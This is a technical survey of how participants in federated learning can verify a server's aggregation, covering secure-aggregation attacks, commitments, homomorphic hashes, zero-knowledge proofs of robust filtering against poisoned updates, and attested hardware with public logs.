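The server can also send each participant a different model in the same round. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that this can defeat secure aggregation completely.

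Secure aggregation assumes that the server has no influence over the numbers honest participants submit. In federated learning it does, because participants compute their updates from the model the server sends them. Pasquini and colleagues found that a server can exploit this to make every participant except its target contribute nothing. If A is the target and B's and C's updates are zero, the total is A's update.

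The attack works with any number of participants, even if the aggregation protocol is perfect. A less conspicuous version affects very few parameters, such as two out of millions, and reveals whether the target's data contain a particular kind of example.

The server adds up these updates correctly, so a check on the sum would find nothing wrong. Participants have to check that they all received the same model, as *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends. One way is to exchange signed hashes, short fingerprints that differ if the models differ.

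Comparing models doesn't help if everyone receives the same manipulated model. In *Scale-MIA* (2023), a malicious server reconstructs large batches of training examples from the summed updates in a single round, without altering the model's architecture. In *FOVA* (2026), Zhu, Gong and colleagues cite a result from the security conference NDSS 2025 that also shows how a server can recover data from sums. They conclude that a protocol should hide the total from the server too.

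Pasquini and colleagues also point out that verifying the total is pointless if the server alone turns it into the next model, because the server could add up the updates correctly and then send out a different model. A hospital that takes part in every round can avoid this by computing the next model itself from the verified total. A phone that joins for one round has no earlier model to start from, so it has to download the current one and needs another way to check it.

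### Checking a sum with commitments

The commitments that let participants prove an update is short enough can also reveal an incorrect sum. A participant commits to a number $w$ by picking a random number $r$ and computing $g^w h^r$. The next example again uses $g = 2$ and $h = 3$ and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

| Participant | Update | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
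| A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 6 | 11 | 18 |

Anyone who has the three commitments can multiply them to get 2 × 12 × 18 = 432, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. The server announces that the updates add up to 6 and the random numbers to 11. Since $2^6 \times 3^{11}$ also leaves 18, the announcement is consistent with the commitments. If the server had announced 7 instead of 6, the remainder would have been 13.

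The check also works for weighted sums. If the server secretly counted C twice, it would get totals of 7 and 13, which leave a remainder of 2 instead of 18. If the published rule gives C double weight, everyone squares C's commitment before multiplying, which also gives 2.

This check assumes that everyone has the same list of genuine commitments. Participants can sign their commitments so that the server can't forge any, but the server can still leave some out. Suppose it claims that C never replied. The commitments of A and B multiply to 24, which leaves a remainder of 1. Their totals of 5 and 9 also give 1, so the check passes. C knows that it sent an update, but A and B can't tell whether the server discarded it or C's connection failed. A missing update is normal with phones, which often drop out, but it would at least raise questions in a group of five hospitals.

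Commitments also take up a lot of space, because a participant needs one for every parameter. Wang and colleagues estimate that the commitments for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 23.5 million parameters, take up 497 megabytes, as much as the update itself. With 100 participants, anyone who wanted to check the sum this way would have to download almost 50 gigabytes per round.

### One short hash for a whole update

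A homomorphic hash reduces an update of any length to a single short value. For an update $x$ with $d$ parameters, a common form is

$$H(x) = g_1^{x_1} g_2^{x_2} \cdots g_d^{x_d}$$

where $g_1$ to $g_d$ are public. Multiplying the hashes of two updates gives the hash of their sum. *VerifyNet*, an early system that combined this kind of check with secure aggregation, used homomorphic hashes, and so did Guo, Liu and colleagues, in *VeriFL*. In VeriFL, the amount of data needed for the check grows with the number of participants but not with the size of the model.

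For a model with two parameters, with $g_1 = 2$ and $g_2 = 3$, an update of (2, 4) has the hash 2 and an update of (3, 5) has the hash 12. These multiply to 24, which leaves 1 when divided by 23, and 1 is also the hash of the summed update, (5, 9). The arithmetic is the same as for commitments, except that the second exponent is another parameter instead of a random number.

Without a random number, the hash doesn't fully hide the update. Someone who suspects an update is one of a few possibilities can hash each one and see which matches. Guo (2022) acknowledged in *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in “VeriFL”* that this broke VeriFL's security proof. The leak matters most when an update can take only a few values, which is unlikely for a large neural network.

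Guo's corrected version hashes the masked updates instead of the real ones:

1. Each participant commits to the secret seeds that generate its masks.
2. It sends the server its masked update and a hash of that masked update.
3. The server publishes the masked total and passes on the hashes.
4. The participants jointly remove the masks from the total, using the seeds they committed to.

Participants check the server by multiplying the hashes and comparing the result with the hash of the masked total. They commit to their seeds first, so dishonest participants can't change their contributions after seeing the outcome. The proof covers a dishonest server that works with some participants. If there are 100 participants and any 67 can recover a missing participant's secrets, the protocol tolerates up to 33 dishonest participants.

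Hashing a large model is slow because it takes one exponentiation per parameter. When Qin and colleagues timed another scheme based on homomorphic hashes, it took 39 seconds per round for ResNet-20, a small network, but 32 minutes for ResNet-18, which has many more parameters.

### Testing the total with random weights

*EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) uses ordinary multiplication and addition instead. Participants agree on a random weight for each parameter, and each participant computes the weighted sum of its own update. With weights of 7 and 4, the update (2, 4) gives 7 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 30, and (3, 5) gives 41. The correct total, (5, 9), gives 71, which is 30 + 41. If the server returns (6, 9), the weighted sum is 78 and the participants reject it.

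A server that knew the weights beforehand could cheat by returning (1, 16), which also gives 71. Some earlier schemes therefore depend on a secret that all participants share and keep from the server, which could forge totals if the secret leaked even once.

EIFL needs no such secret. The server first sends out the masked total, and the participants generate the weights from a hash of it. The server can't fit the total to the weights, because changing the total changes the weights. If it sent participants different totals, they would generate different weights, and their weighted sums would almost certainly not match.

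The protocol's six stages took about 8.8 seconds of computing per participant in a test with 100 participants and 100,000 parameters, including about 0.17 seconds for the check. The check added 8 kilobytes of data per participant, regardless of the model's size. The participants remove the masks themselves, so the server never has access to the real total.

To pass the check, a cheating server needs only a wrong total whose weighted sum happens to match, so the protection depends on how many values that sum can take, not on the size of the model. Liao and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they argue that the server would have to search through every possible model to find one that passes.

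They also assume that no participant helps the server. In the example, B could make the false total (6, 9) pass by reporting 48 instead of 41. Liao and colleagues consider verification infeasible when participants lie this way, but Guo offers a proof for a server with dishonest accomplices, though it requires slower arithmetic.

### A proof from the server

zkFL makes the server prove that it did the sum correctly. Each participant sends the server its update, its random numbers, its commitments and a signature. The server then produces a zero-knowledge proof of three facts: the commitments contain the updates it used, those updates add up to the announced total, and the right participants signed the commitments.

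The commitments are public inputs to the proof, so a participant can look for its own among them. Rizzini and colleagues note that this lets each participant check that the server included its update. But a participant whose commitment is missing can't prove to the others that it sent one.

For ResNet-50, the server needed 55 minutes to produce the proof, and checking it took about 27 minutes. Each participant also needed 10 to 20 minutes to compute the commitments for ResNet-18, which has about half as many parameters. Wang and colleagues regard these times as practical, but at 27 minutes per round, each participant would spend 135 hours checking proofs over 300 rounds.

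Their alternative moves the checking to a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. These computers check the proof and record a hash of the commitments to the total. Participants in the next round look up the hash before training, which helps phones that missed the previous round. They must wait until the record is final, which takes about 15 minutes on Ethereum and an hour on Bitcoin.

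Participants could check the sum alone without such an elaborate proof. If the server also published the total of the random numbers, they could multiply the commitments as in the earlier example. zkFL also gives up the privacy of secure aggregation, because the server sees every update.

### Signatures that add up

Bottoni and colleagues keep the updates masked and have participants sign them with multi-key homomorphic authenticators, which let the server combine signatures made with different secret keys. The combined signature is valid only for the sum of the signed updates, and only when checked with the signers' public keys. If the server alters the total or adds an update of its own, the check fails.

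A trusted party has to generate public parameters before training starts, but can then go offline. Participants publish their keys on a list that everyone can read. In each round, they upload their masked updates and signatures, then download the total and the combined signature.

For a million parameters, signing took 2.8 seconds and checking took 10 milliseconds. The server took about 15 milliseconds to combine the signatures of 1,000 participants. For models with up to 10 million parameters, the signatures added only about 3 kilobytes to each upload. These figures exclude masking. They come from a machine with 32 virtual processors, so a phone would probably take longer to sign.

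The cryptography works with whole numbers, so participants have to round their updates. Rounding to four decimal places didn't affect accuracy, but rounding to two reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79% to 10%, no better than guessing.

The protocol as described doesn't handle participants that drop out, although Bottoni and colleagues say it could be extended to do so. This is harder than it may seem because the server would have to tell everyone whose keys to use, and a missing key could mean either that a participant lost their connection or that the server excluded them.

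### Participants that send once and leave

FOVA and SealAgg, both from 2026, require only one message from each participant per round. This suits phones, which may not stay connected for the several exchanges that most masking protocols need.

FOVA uses Paillier encryption, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. The server can therefore add up the updates without being able to read the total, and participants can check the result. Zhu and colleagues report that FOVA is up to three orders of magnitude faster than the most closely related earlier protocols. They acknowledge that its full guarantee applies only when everyone takes part. They weakened the guarantee to tolerate dropouts, because a deliberate omission can't be distinguished from a genuine dropout.

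In *SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), participants can disconnect as soon as they have uploaded their updates. Before encrypting an update, each participant attaches two sums of its parameters, computed with hidden weights, and a value that ties the update to its context. The servers add up these check values along with the parameters.

With a single weighted sum and the weights from the earlier example, A would upload (2, 4, 30) and B would upload (3, 5, 41). The total is (5, 9, 71). A server that changed the 5 to a 6 would also have to change the 71 to 78, but it can't calculate the new sum without the weights.

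In SealAgg, three servers share the work and do all the checking, so participants don't verify anything themselves. Instead of trusting a single server, participants have to trust that the three won't all conspire.

### Looking for a temporary marker

Qin and colleagues avoid this cryptography. In each round, one secretly chosen participant plants a harmless backdoor in its update and looks for it in the model the server returns. Planting the backdoor and checking for it took 1 second for ResNet-18, compared with 32 minutes for the scheme based on homomorphic hashes.

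The checker amplifies the backdoor tenfold and accepts the round if the new model gives the chosen label to at least 70% of the marked pictures. In the experiments, the share reached this threshold when the server was honest and fell to about 10% when the server left out the checker's update.

Before training starts, a trusted party or a secure shuffling protocol gives each participant a secret turn to check the server's sum. In a group of ten hospitals, each one checks once every ten rounds. If the server always leaves out the same hospital's update, that hospital will notice within ten rounds. If it leaves out a random hospital's update each time, the chance that a checker notices within ten rounds is only 65%.

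The fixed order of turns is a weakness. The checker tells everyone whether it accepts the result. If the server can identify who made the announcement, it will have the whole schedule after ten rounds. In each later round, it could include the checker's update and tamper with the others.

If a cryptographic check fails, anyone who has the commitments can confirm that they don't match the announced total. A missing marker, by contrast, is a statistical sign that something happened to one participant's update, and only that participant sees it, so the others can't easily tell whether an accusation is honest. Even if the accuser showed them its marked pictures, the model might fail to recognise the pictures because the accuser never planted the marker.

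### The right updates, the right sum and the same result

Rizzini and colleagues separate three claims a server might have to back up. The table shows how many of the 13 systems in their survey support each one, and how easy the researchers think it is to implement, on a scale where 5 is easiest.

| Claim | Systems | Ease of implementation |
|---|---|---|
| The server admitted the right updates | 2 | 4.5 |
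| It combined them by the declared rule | 10 | 2 |
| Everyone received the same result | 3 | 5 |

A server can satisfy one claim while violating another. When it dropped C and announced a total of 5, it added the remaining updates correctly but left out one it should have included. In the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the sum can be correct even though the server sent participants different models.

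The most popular claim is also the hardest to support, because the work grows with both the number of participants and the size of the model. Showing that everyone received the same result may need only a short hash of the model in a shared record. The ease ratings are the researchers' qualitative judgements, but the small numbers of systems suggest that some easy protections have received too little attention.

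The survey covers only systems that use zero-knowledge proofs or trusted execution environments. Two of its four authors work for Horizen Labs, a proof-technology company, so it isn't a neutral guide to which approach is best. It leaves out custom schemes such as VerifyNet because outsiders can't check them without secret parameters that only the participants receive, and because these schemes can't show that the server admitted the right updates.

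The objection about secret parameters doesn't apply to every custom scheme. In the design by Bottoni and colleagues, an auditor could check the result using the total, the combined signature and the public keys. The objection about admission is more serious. A hash or signature can confirm which updates went into a sum, but it can't reveal an update that the server ignored. General-purpose proofs have a similar problem unless participants can record their submissions somewhere the server doesn't control.

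### When the sum is correct but the updates are poisoned

A correct sum of poisoned updates passes all of these checks. If C sends 100 instead of 1 and commits to it honestly, the commitments of A, B and C will match a total of 105. Guo states that the corrected VeriFL doesn't prevent poisoning. It also doesn't stop a participant from sending numbers so large that the total wraps around; preventing that would require an additional range proof.

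These methods also work only for sums and weighted averages. Multiplying commitments gives a commitment to the total, but there is no similar operation for a median or for a rule that discards outliers. If an honest server removes C's 100 as an outlier, the total falls to 5 and no longer matches the three commitments, so A and B can't distinguish this from cheating.

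## Can the server prove that it filtered out bad updates without revealing them?

A server can prove that it applied a published filter to every update without showing participants the updates or which ones it rejected. By current estimates, this takes minutes per round for a model with a million parameters if the filter uses mostly additions and multiplications. But in the most complete single-server design, the server still sees every update, and an honest participant can't find out whether its update was rejected.

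### Why a median costs more to prove than a sum

Proving a sum takes hardly any work, because anyone can multiply the commitments to the individual numbers to get a commitment to their total. Proving a multiplication of two hidden numbers takes a little work, and proving a comparison takes much more because it needs a range proof. To show that 9 is at least 5, for example, the server has to show that the difference, 4, is not negative, which requires a separate check for each binary digit.

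*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), which is about images, not federated learning, gives an exact count of the multiplication steps in a proof that two lists of 128 numbers are close to each other. The 128 subtractions take none, the 128 squarings take one each, and the final comparison takes 21. Another 130 steps link the parts together.

A median needs many comparisons. The server can't simply prove that it ran an ordinary sorting program, because the program's next step depends on the data, so the sequence of steps would reveal something about the updates. It needs a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any input. *Tulva* (2026), a system for computing on encrypted data, uses a well-known sequence called Batcher's network. For $n$ values, where $n$ is a power of two, the number of comparisons is

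$$\frac{n}{4}\left((\log_2 n)^2 - \log_2 n + 4\right) - 1$$

Sorting the values that 16 participants submit for one parameter takes 63 comparisons. The server has to sort each parameter separately, so a model with a million parameters needs 63 million comparisons. The server can instead state the median and prove which values lie on either side of it, but this still takes about one comparison per participant for each parameter, or 16 million in total.

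Krum needs fewer comparisons but measures the distance between every pair of updates. With 16 participants there are 120 pairs, so a model with a million parameters requires 120 million multiplications. Measuring each update against the mean takes about 17 million, and the server then needs only one or two comparisons per participant to decide which updates to keep. Lesaignoux and colleagues designed their filter this way to reduce the computation.

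### From commitments to a filtered average

Their filter looks only at the direction of an update. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. Each round has four steps:

1. Each participant scales its update to a length of 1 and commits to every parameter and to the original length. It publishes the signed commitments in a record that nobody can alter, and sends the server the numbers inside them.
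2. The server adds up the scaled updates. The total points in the same direction as their mean and serves as the reference. The server calculates each update's cosine similarity to it.
3. The server keeps the updates whose similarity reaches a published threshold.
4. It restores the original lengths of the updates it kept and averages them.

Suppose A, B and C are honest, D is an attacker, and the model has two parameters. The scaled updates add up to (2.0, 0.8), which has a length of 2.15.

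| Participant | Scaled update | Inner product with the total | Cosine similarity | Similarity if D had not taken part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.08 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| C | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.12 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| D | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.56 | −0.26 | – |

The inner product multiplies matching parameters and adds up the results. Dividing it by the two lengths gives the similarity. With a threshold of 0.6, the server keeps A and B and rejects C and D.

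Divisions and square roots are awkward to prove, and the similarity contains both, because a length is the square root of a sum of squares. Lesaignoux and colleagues therefore rearrange the test. If $w_i$ is a scaled update, $\bar w$ the total and $\tau$ the threshold, the server has to prove that

$$\frac{\bar w \cdot w_i}{\lVert \bar w \rVert \, \lVert w_i \rVert} \ge \tau$$

The length of $w_i$ is 1, so it drops out. Multiplying both sides by $\lVert \bar w \rVert$ removes the division, and squaring both sides removes the square root:

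$$(\bar w \cdot w_i)^2 \ge \tau^2 \lVert \bar w \rVert^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \bar w \cdot w_i \ge 0$$

For C, the left side is 1.12² = 1.25 and the right side is 0.36 × 4.64 = 1.67, so C fails. The second condition is necessary because squaring removes the sign. An update of (−1, 0) has an inner product of −2 with the total. The square of that is 4, so the update would pass the first condition even though it points almost opposite to the total.

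The proofs work with whole numbers, so participants multiply every value by a large power of two and round it. The prototype uses a factor of $2^{23}$, which turns 0.5 into 4,194,304. A much larger factor would make later numbers in the calculation wrap around. For 1,000 participants and a million parameters, a standard 256-bit group allows a factor of $2^{24}$.

### Averaging without revealing how many updates passed

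For each participant, the server commits to a bit, which is 1 if it accepted the update and 0 if it rejected it. The proof covers both possibilities, so anyone who checks it learns that the bit is correct but not which value it has. The server then multiplies each update by its hidden bit, which removes the rejected updates from the sum.

The server also has to divide by the number of accepted updates without revealing that number. Multiplying the commitments to the bits gives everyone a commitment to the count, $m$. If the accepted values for one parameter add up to $S$, the server announces a rounded average $z$ and proves that

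$$-m \le 2(mz - S) \le m$$

Suppose three accepted values add up to 20. The average is 6.67, so the server announces 7. The middle term is 2 × (21 − 20) = 2, which lies between −3 and 3. If the server had announced 8, the middle term would have been 8 and the proof would have failed.

Hiding the count adds two small range checks per parameter, or two million for a model with a million parameters. If the count were public, the server could reveal the sums and participants could divide by the count themselves.

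Anyone who checks the proof also confirms that it covers every signed submission published before the deadline, so the server can't drop an update unnoticed, as it could if only the sum were checked. Signatures that show only that the signer belongs to the group can hide who took part in a round and still prevent anyone from submitting twice.

In the basic version, the server checks that each scaled update has a length of 1, so a server that colludes with a participant could accept an update that doesn't. An optional proof from every participant prevents this.

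### Accuracy under six attacks

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the filter on FEMNIST, on an artificial tabular dataset called Synthetic, and on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled as positive or negative. The Synthetic and Sentiment140 tests had 20 participants each. For FEMNIST, the paper gives 30 participants in one place and 50 in another. Attackers made up 10% to 40% of participants.

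The attacks tested were label flipping, LIE, Min-Max, Min-Sum, an attack from Fang and colleagues that pushes each parameter in the wrong direction, and Mimic, in which all attackers copy one honest participant's update so that it counts too much. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, compared with plain averaging when nobody attacks. FLAegis, an earlier filter by some of the same researchers, uses operations that are impractical to prove.

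| Rule | FEMNIST | Sentiment140 | Synthetic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable filter | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| FLAegis | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Median | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Krum | 3.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.1 |

With the provable filter, accuracy is therefore about one point lower than with FLAegis. The filter does about as well as the median, which was better on two of the three datasets. Three other detection methods lost 10 to 22 points on average because each failed badly against at least one attack.

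On FEMNIST, the filter reportedly classified every participant correctly under five of the six attacks. Under the sixth, Min-Sum, it classified 91% correctly when 10% of participants were attackers and 81% when 40% were. The perfect score for Mimic is puzzling because an exact copy of an honest update has the same similarity as the original, so the filter has to accept or reject both and misclassify one of them.

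None of the six attacks was designed for this filter. That matters more than it would if the rule were secret, because an attacker can read the published rule and plan around it.

### What the proofs cost

The prototype produced and checked its proofs within minutes, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. For larger models, Lesaignoux and colleagues estimated the times per round on a cloud server.

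| Participants | Parameters | Producing the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 100 | 1 million | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 359 seconds | 84 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

These figures are rough. With 100 participants, the estimated proving time rises by only about a third when the number of parameters increases tenfold, although according to the paper, the main proofs grow in proportion to both the number of parameters and the number of participants.

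The optional proof that a scaled update has the right length would take each participant another 156 seconds for a million parameters. With 1,000 participants, checking all these proofs would take 28 minutes, twice as long as checking the server's own proof. A checker also needs everyone's commitments, which at about 30 bytes each come to 3 gigabytes for 100 participants and a million parameters.

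Lesaignoux and colleagues consider such delays acceptable when the participants are organisations, such as hospitals training on medical scans, because collecting and preparing the scans takes far longer than a round of training. The checks would be impractical for phones.

### Attackers help to set the reference

The filter compares each update with a total that includes the attackers' updates. In the example, the server rejected D, but D still changed the result by pulling the reference away from C, whose similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.52, below the threshold. If all four updates had an original length of 1, the server's average would be (0.9, 0.3), compared with (0.87, 0) for the three honest participants. The server's proof would still be valid because the server followed the rule exactly.

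Scaling each update to unit length limits this effect, because an attacker can't dominate the reference by sending a very large update. But the final average uses the original lengths, and the protocol's description doesn't include a cap on them as a defence. An update that passes the direction test could therefore still have far too much weight in the average. Adding a norm bound to the filter would address this with little extra work, because each participant has already committed to its update's length.

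Participants also have to trust the server with their privacy, though they don't have to trust its arithmetic. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately did not try to hide updates from the server, because they thought solving all three problems at once was too much for one paper.

### Other ways to divide the work

*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also uses a single server, but its system, CustodianFL, keeps the filter's threshold secret. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) spreads the work over several servers, and *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has participants calculate their own weights. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call their system zkFL, but it is separate from the 2023 system of the same name, which proves only plain sums.

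| System | Who sees individual updates | What is proved | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | the server | similarities, decisions and final average | anyone |
| CustodianFL | the server | detection and removal of suspicious updates | participants |
| PRoVEFL | nobody, if at least one server is honest | the differences or distances used by the filter | the other servers |
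| ByzSFL | nobody, if the two servers don't collude | each participant's weight and encryption | one of the servers |
| zkFL (2026) | presumably the server | the server's aggregation | participants |

CustodianFL filters in two stages. The server first compares each participant's model with the previous global model and with that participant's own earlier model. If any similarity is suspiciously low, the server measures every model's distance from the previous global model and removes models whose distance is more than a set number of standard deviations above the average. Han and colleagues mostly set that number to 0.5. If the distances followed a bell curve, the second stage would remove about 31% of participants whenever it ran, even if all of them were honest.

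Lesaignoux and colleagues rearrange the formula to avoid square roots, whereas CustodianFL keeps the square roots and checks them. The server supplies a whole number $x$ as the square root of $y$ and proves that $x^2 \le y \le (x+1)^2$. For 20, it would supply 4, because 20 lies between 16 and 25. For a division, it supplies the quotient and remainder. The system also saves work by examining only the second-to-last layer of the model. The proof is 128 bytes, whatever the size of the calculation, but it requires a one-time setup with secret numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so the server shouldn't run the setup alone.

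In PRoVEFL, participants encrypt their updates and send each server a different part. The servers calculate with the encrypted values and can decrypt a result only if all of them cooperate. To avoid slow comparisons on encrypted data, they multiply the values by a secret number before decrypting the differences between them. Suppose three participants send 2, 3 and 9 for one parameter and the secret number is 7. The servers see gaps of 7 and 42, which is enough to sort the values. Each server checks the others' results against the participants' commitments, and an honest server withholds its part of the decryption if a check fails. Any server can also stop training this way, because decryption requires all of them.

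The amount of data the servers exchange also depends heavily on the choice of rule. These figures are for 100,000 parameters and two servers.

| Rule | 10 participants | 200 participants |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 0.03 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 GB | 5.9 GB |
| Krum | 0.11 GB | 26.2 GB |

PRoVEFL's privacy is weaker than the table of systems suggests. Multiplying by a secret number hides the size of the gaps but not their proportions, so the servers also learn that one gap is six times the other. Kasyap and colleagues add a random amount to each result to protect the secret number, but this amount has to be small enough to preserve the order, so it barely changes the proportions of large gaps. The commitments are a more serious problem because participants publish $g^u$ for each parameter $u$ without the random number that normally hides $u$. Anyone can therefore look for $u$ by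 trying all the values a rounded parameter might have.

In ByzSFL, participants produce the proofs instead of a server. One server sends them the reference update that FLTrust uses, and each participant uses it to calculate the weight of its own update. The participant then encrypts the weighted update and proves that both the weight and the encryption are correct. A second server checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted updates, and the first server decrypts only the total.

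The proofs are small and quick to produce. For 304,000 parameters, a participant needs about 8 seconds to produce an 803-byte proof. Encrypting the update takes 76 seconds and produces a 128-megabyte upload. With 19,000 parameters, a round took 38 seconds, compared with 54 minutes for a version that did the whole calculation on encrypted data.

But ByzSFL proves only what the participants did, so the second server could leave out a valid update or accept a false proof from an accomplice without participants knowing. If the two servers colluded, they could also decrypt every update.

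Tang and colleagues' 2026 zkFL is meant for networks of drones and airships. The server adjusts each participant's weight using a method they call inference-guided detection, which requires neither a clean dataset nor an estimate of the number of attackers. One proof per round lets participants check the aggregation without seeing one another's updates.

### A public rule with secret decisions

If an operator publishes its filter, participants and auditors can check that the server applied it, but attackers can study it too. In the tests of robust rules, keeping the rule secret usually preserved only about 3 points of accuracy, although it mattered more for rules with an unusual weakness.

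Because CustodianFL keeps its threshold secret, the proof shows only that the server used some threshold. A dishonest server could choose one after seeing the updates to exclude a particular participant. To prevent this, the server would have to commit to the threshold before the round. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) proposes a similar approach, in which the operator fixes the choice of robust rule in a policy before the round starts. The proof shows that the server followed the policy but hides details that attackers could exploit.

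In the design by Lesaignoux and colleagues, an attacker knows the rule and the threshold but can't calculate in advance exactly how similar its update will be to the reference, because the reference depends on updates that other participants send in the same round. Hiding the decisions keeps the attacker from directly seeing afterwards whether its update passed. Even the number of rejections would help an attacker who controls several participants. In ByzSFL, by contrast, participants receive the reference beforehand, so an attacker can calculate its update's exact weight before sending it.

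The returned model still gives attackers some feedback, which the guarantee doesn't cover. If the server accepts most updates, attackers can also estimate the reference fairly well from the change in the model. Lesaignoux and colleagues didn't compare attackers who learn the decisions with attackers who don't, so nobody knows how much protection this secrecy provides.

Hiding which updates were excluded disadvantages an honest participant. In the example, C could verify that the server had followed the rule, but not that the rule had excluded C. A hospital in that position wouldn't know to check its data for errors. It also couldn't object that the filter regularly rejects updates from hospitals with unusual patients, and it might spend months training a model that contains nothing from its own data. The server could notify the hospital privately, but the protocol doesn't require it to.

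Such exclusions would be common in one variant of the protocol, which uses the average similarity as the threshold. Unless all similarities are equal, at least one participant falls below the average, so the server rejects honest participants even when nobody attacks. Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge that this could exclude up to half of them. They describe an extra test of whether the updates fall into two groups, but it adds computation to the proof.

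Secrecy keeps the other members from treating a rejected hospital as an attacker. A server could preserve that protection and still inform the hospital by waiting until training is over, then privately opening the commitments to the bits that record whether each of its updates was accepted. The hospital would then have proof of which rounds included its updates. An attacker could ask for the same information, which would come too late to help it attack that model but could help it attack the next one.

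## Can attested hardware and public logs make the server's work checkable?

Participants can check which program a server runs if the program runs in a trusted execution environment and the processor signs a statement identifying it. If the operator also publishes the source code and records every approved program in a public log, outsiders can check too. Google now trains keyboard models this way, without the long computations that cryptographic proofs require. However, the guarantee depends on the chip's security, and researchers have recently broken the protections of several generations of Intel and AMD processors.

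### From a measurement to an encrypted upload

Remote attestation starts with a measurement, which is a hash of the program, its settings and its starting state. Rizzini and colleagues write the measurement $m$ and the signed statement $q$, known as a quote, as

$$m = H(\text{code} \,\|\, \text{config} \,\|\, \text{init}), \qquad q = \text{Sign}(sk,\; m \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, ud)$$

The bars join pieces of data end to end. The hardware holds the secret key $sk$, the nonce is a random number that the participant chooses, and $ud$ is data from the program, usually a public encryption key. The check has five steps:

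1. The operator publishes the program and its expected measurement.
2. The processor measures the program as it loads and signs the quote.
3. The participant checks the signature using certificates from the chip maker.
4. It compares the measurement with the published value.
5. If they match, it encrypts its data with the key in the quote and sends it.

If the server swapped federated averaging for a version that ignored participant B, the measurement would change and participants would refuse to send anything. The nonce prevents the server from reusing an old quote. Including the encryption key in the quote prevents the server from showing a genuine quote from one machine while collecting data on another, because only the measured program can decrypt the data.

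### What reproducible builds and a public log add

A matching hash shows only that the server runs the program the operator named. To find out what the program does, someone has to read its source code and confirm that the program was compiled from that code. A reproducible build makes the confirmation possible, because anyone who compiles the published code in the prescribed way gets an identical file with the same hash.

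Participants also need to know that everyone else is checking against the same hashes. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways for phones to decide which programs to accept. In the simpler one, each phone receives a list of approved hashes and keeps a record of what it accepted. An outsider would have to examine every phone to be sure none had received a different list.

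In the other, a phone accepts a program only if the company has signed its hash and the signature appears in an append-only public log. Anyone can detect an attempt to alter or delete an entry. An outsider who watches the log can therefore list every program that any phone would accept, without examining any phones. Google uses Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit. Phones check a signed proof that the entry is in the log instead of searching the log themselves, so the check depends on the log's operator protecting its signing key.

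The log exposes a bad program but doesn't block it. If Google signed and logged a program that released raw data, phones would accept it until someone noticed. Phones could also require a signature from an independent auditor, but Google's production system didn't use this option when Eichner and colleagues revised their paper in March 2025.

Few participants could audit the code themselves. According to Eichner and colleagues, a single expert can review the firmware that starts the protected machine, but the version for demanding workloads also includes a Linux kernel and distribution. A phone owner therefore relies on specialists to read the code, and on at least one of them to report any problems publicly.

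### Google's ledger and access policies

In Eichner and colleagues' system, an attested program called the ledger holds the decryption keys, and separate programs process the data. Each phone ties its upload to an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data, their privacy settings and how many times they may use it. The ledger releases a key only to an attested program that the policy allows. The phone needs to check only the ledger and the policy, and the processing can start days later.

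Differential privacy depends on noise, and limiting the number of uses keeps an analyst from averaging that noise away. If an analyst could run the same calculation 100 times with fresh noise, averaging the results would shrink the noise to a tenth. The ledger keeps its usage records in the same memory as the keys, so an operator who restarted it to erase the records would also erase the keys and lose access to the data.

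For training, the access policy contains the Python program itself. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. It may resume from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier state, because it would then release a second version of a model it had already released, with different noise.

The operator can still keep some of the processing secret. When it runs, the program may load private settings or a private function that transforms each user's data separately. Auditors can confirm that the privacy guarantee holds whatever this function does. The function could therefore blank out the data of everyone in one region without violating the guarantee. So outsiders can verify a limit on each user's influence without learning exactly how the data shape the model.

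### Analytics in production

Companies first used these systems widely for analytics, which produces statistics instead of a trained model. Google used its system to find words missing from Gboard's vocabulary, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes analytics as the system's main production use at the time. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe a language model that runs inside the protected hardware and sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic. Analysts see only noisy totals for each topic.

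Meta built its PAPAYA analytics system on Intel's SGX hardware. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the system on nearly 100 million Android devices. Before sending data, a phone checks the program's hash, its settings and the key exchange, and it can reject a query whose privacy settings are too weak. The protected program only adds up reports, removes results below a threshold and adds noise, which makes it easier to audit than a training program.

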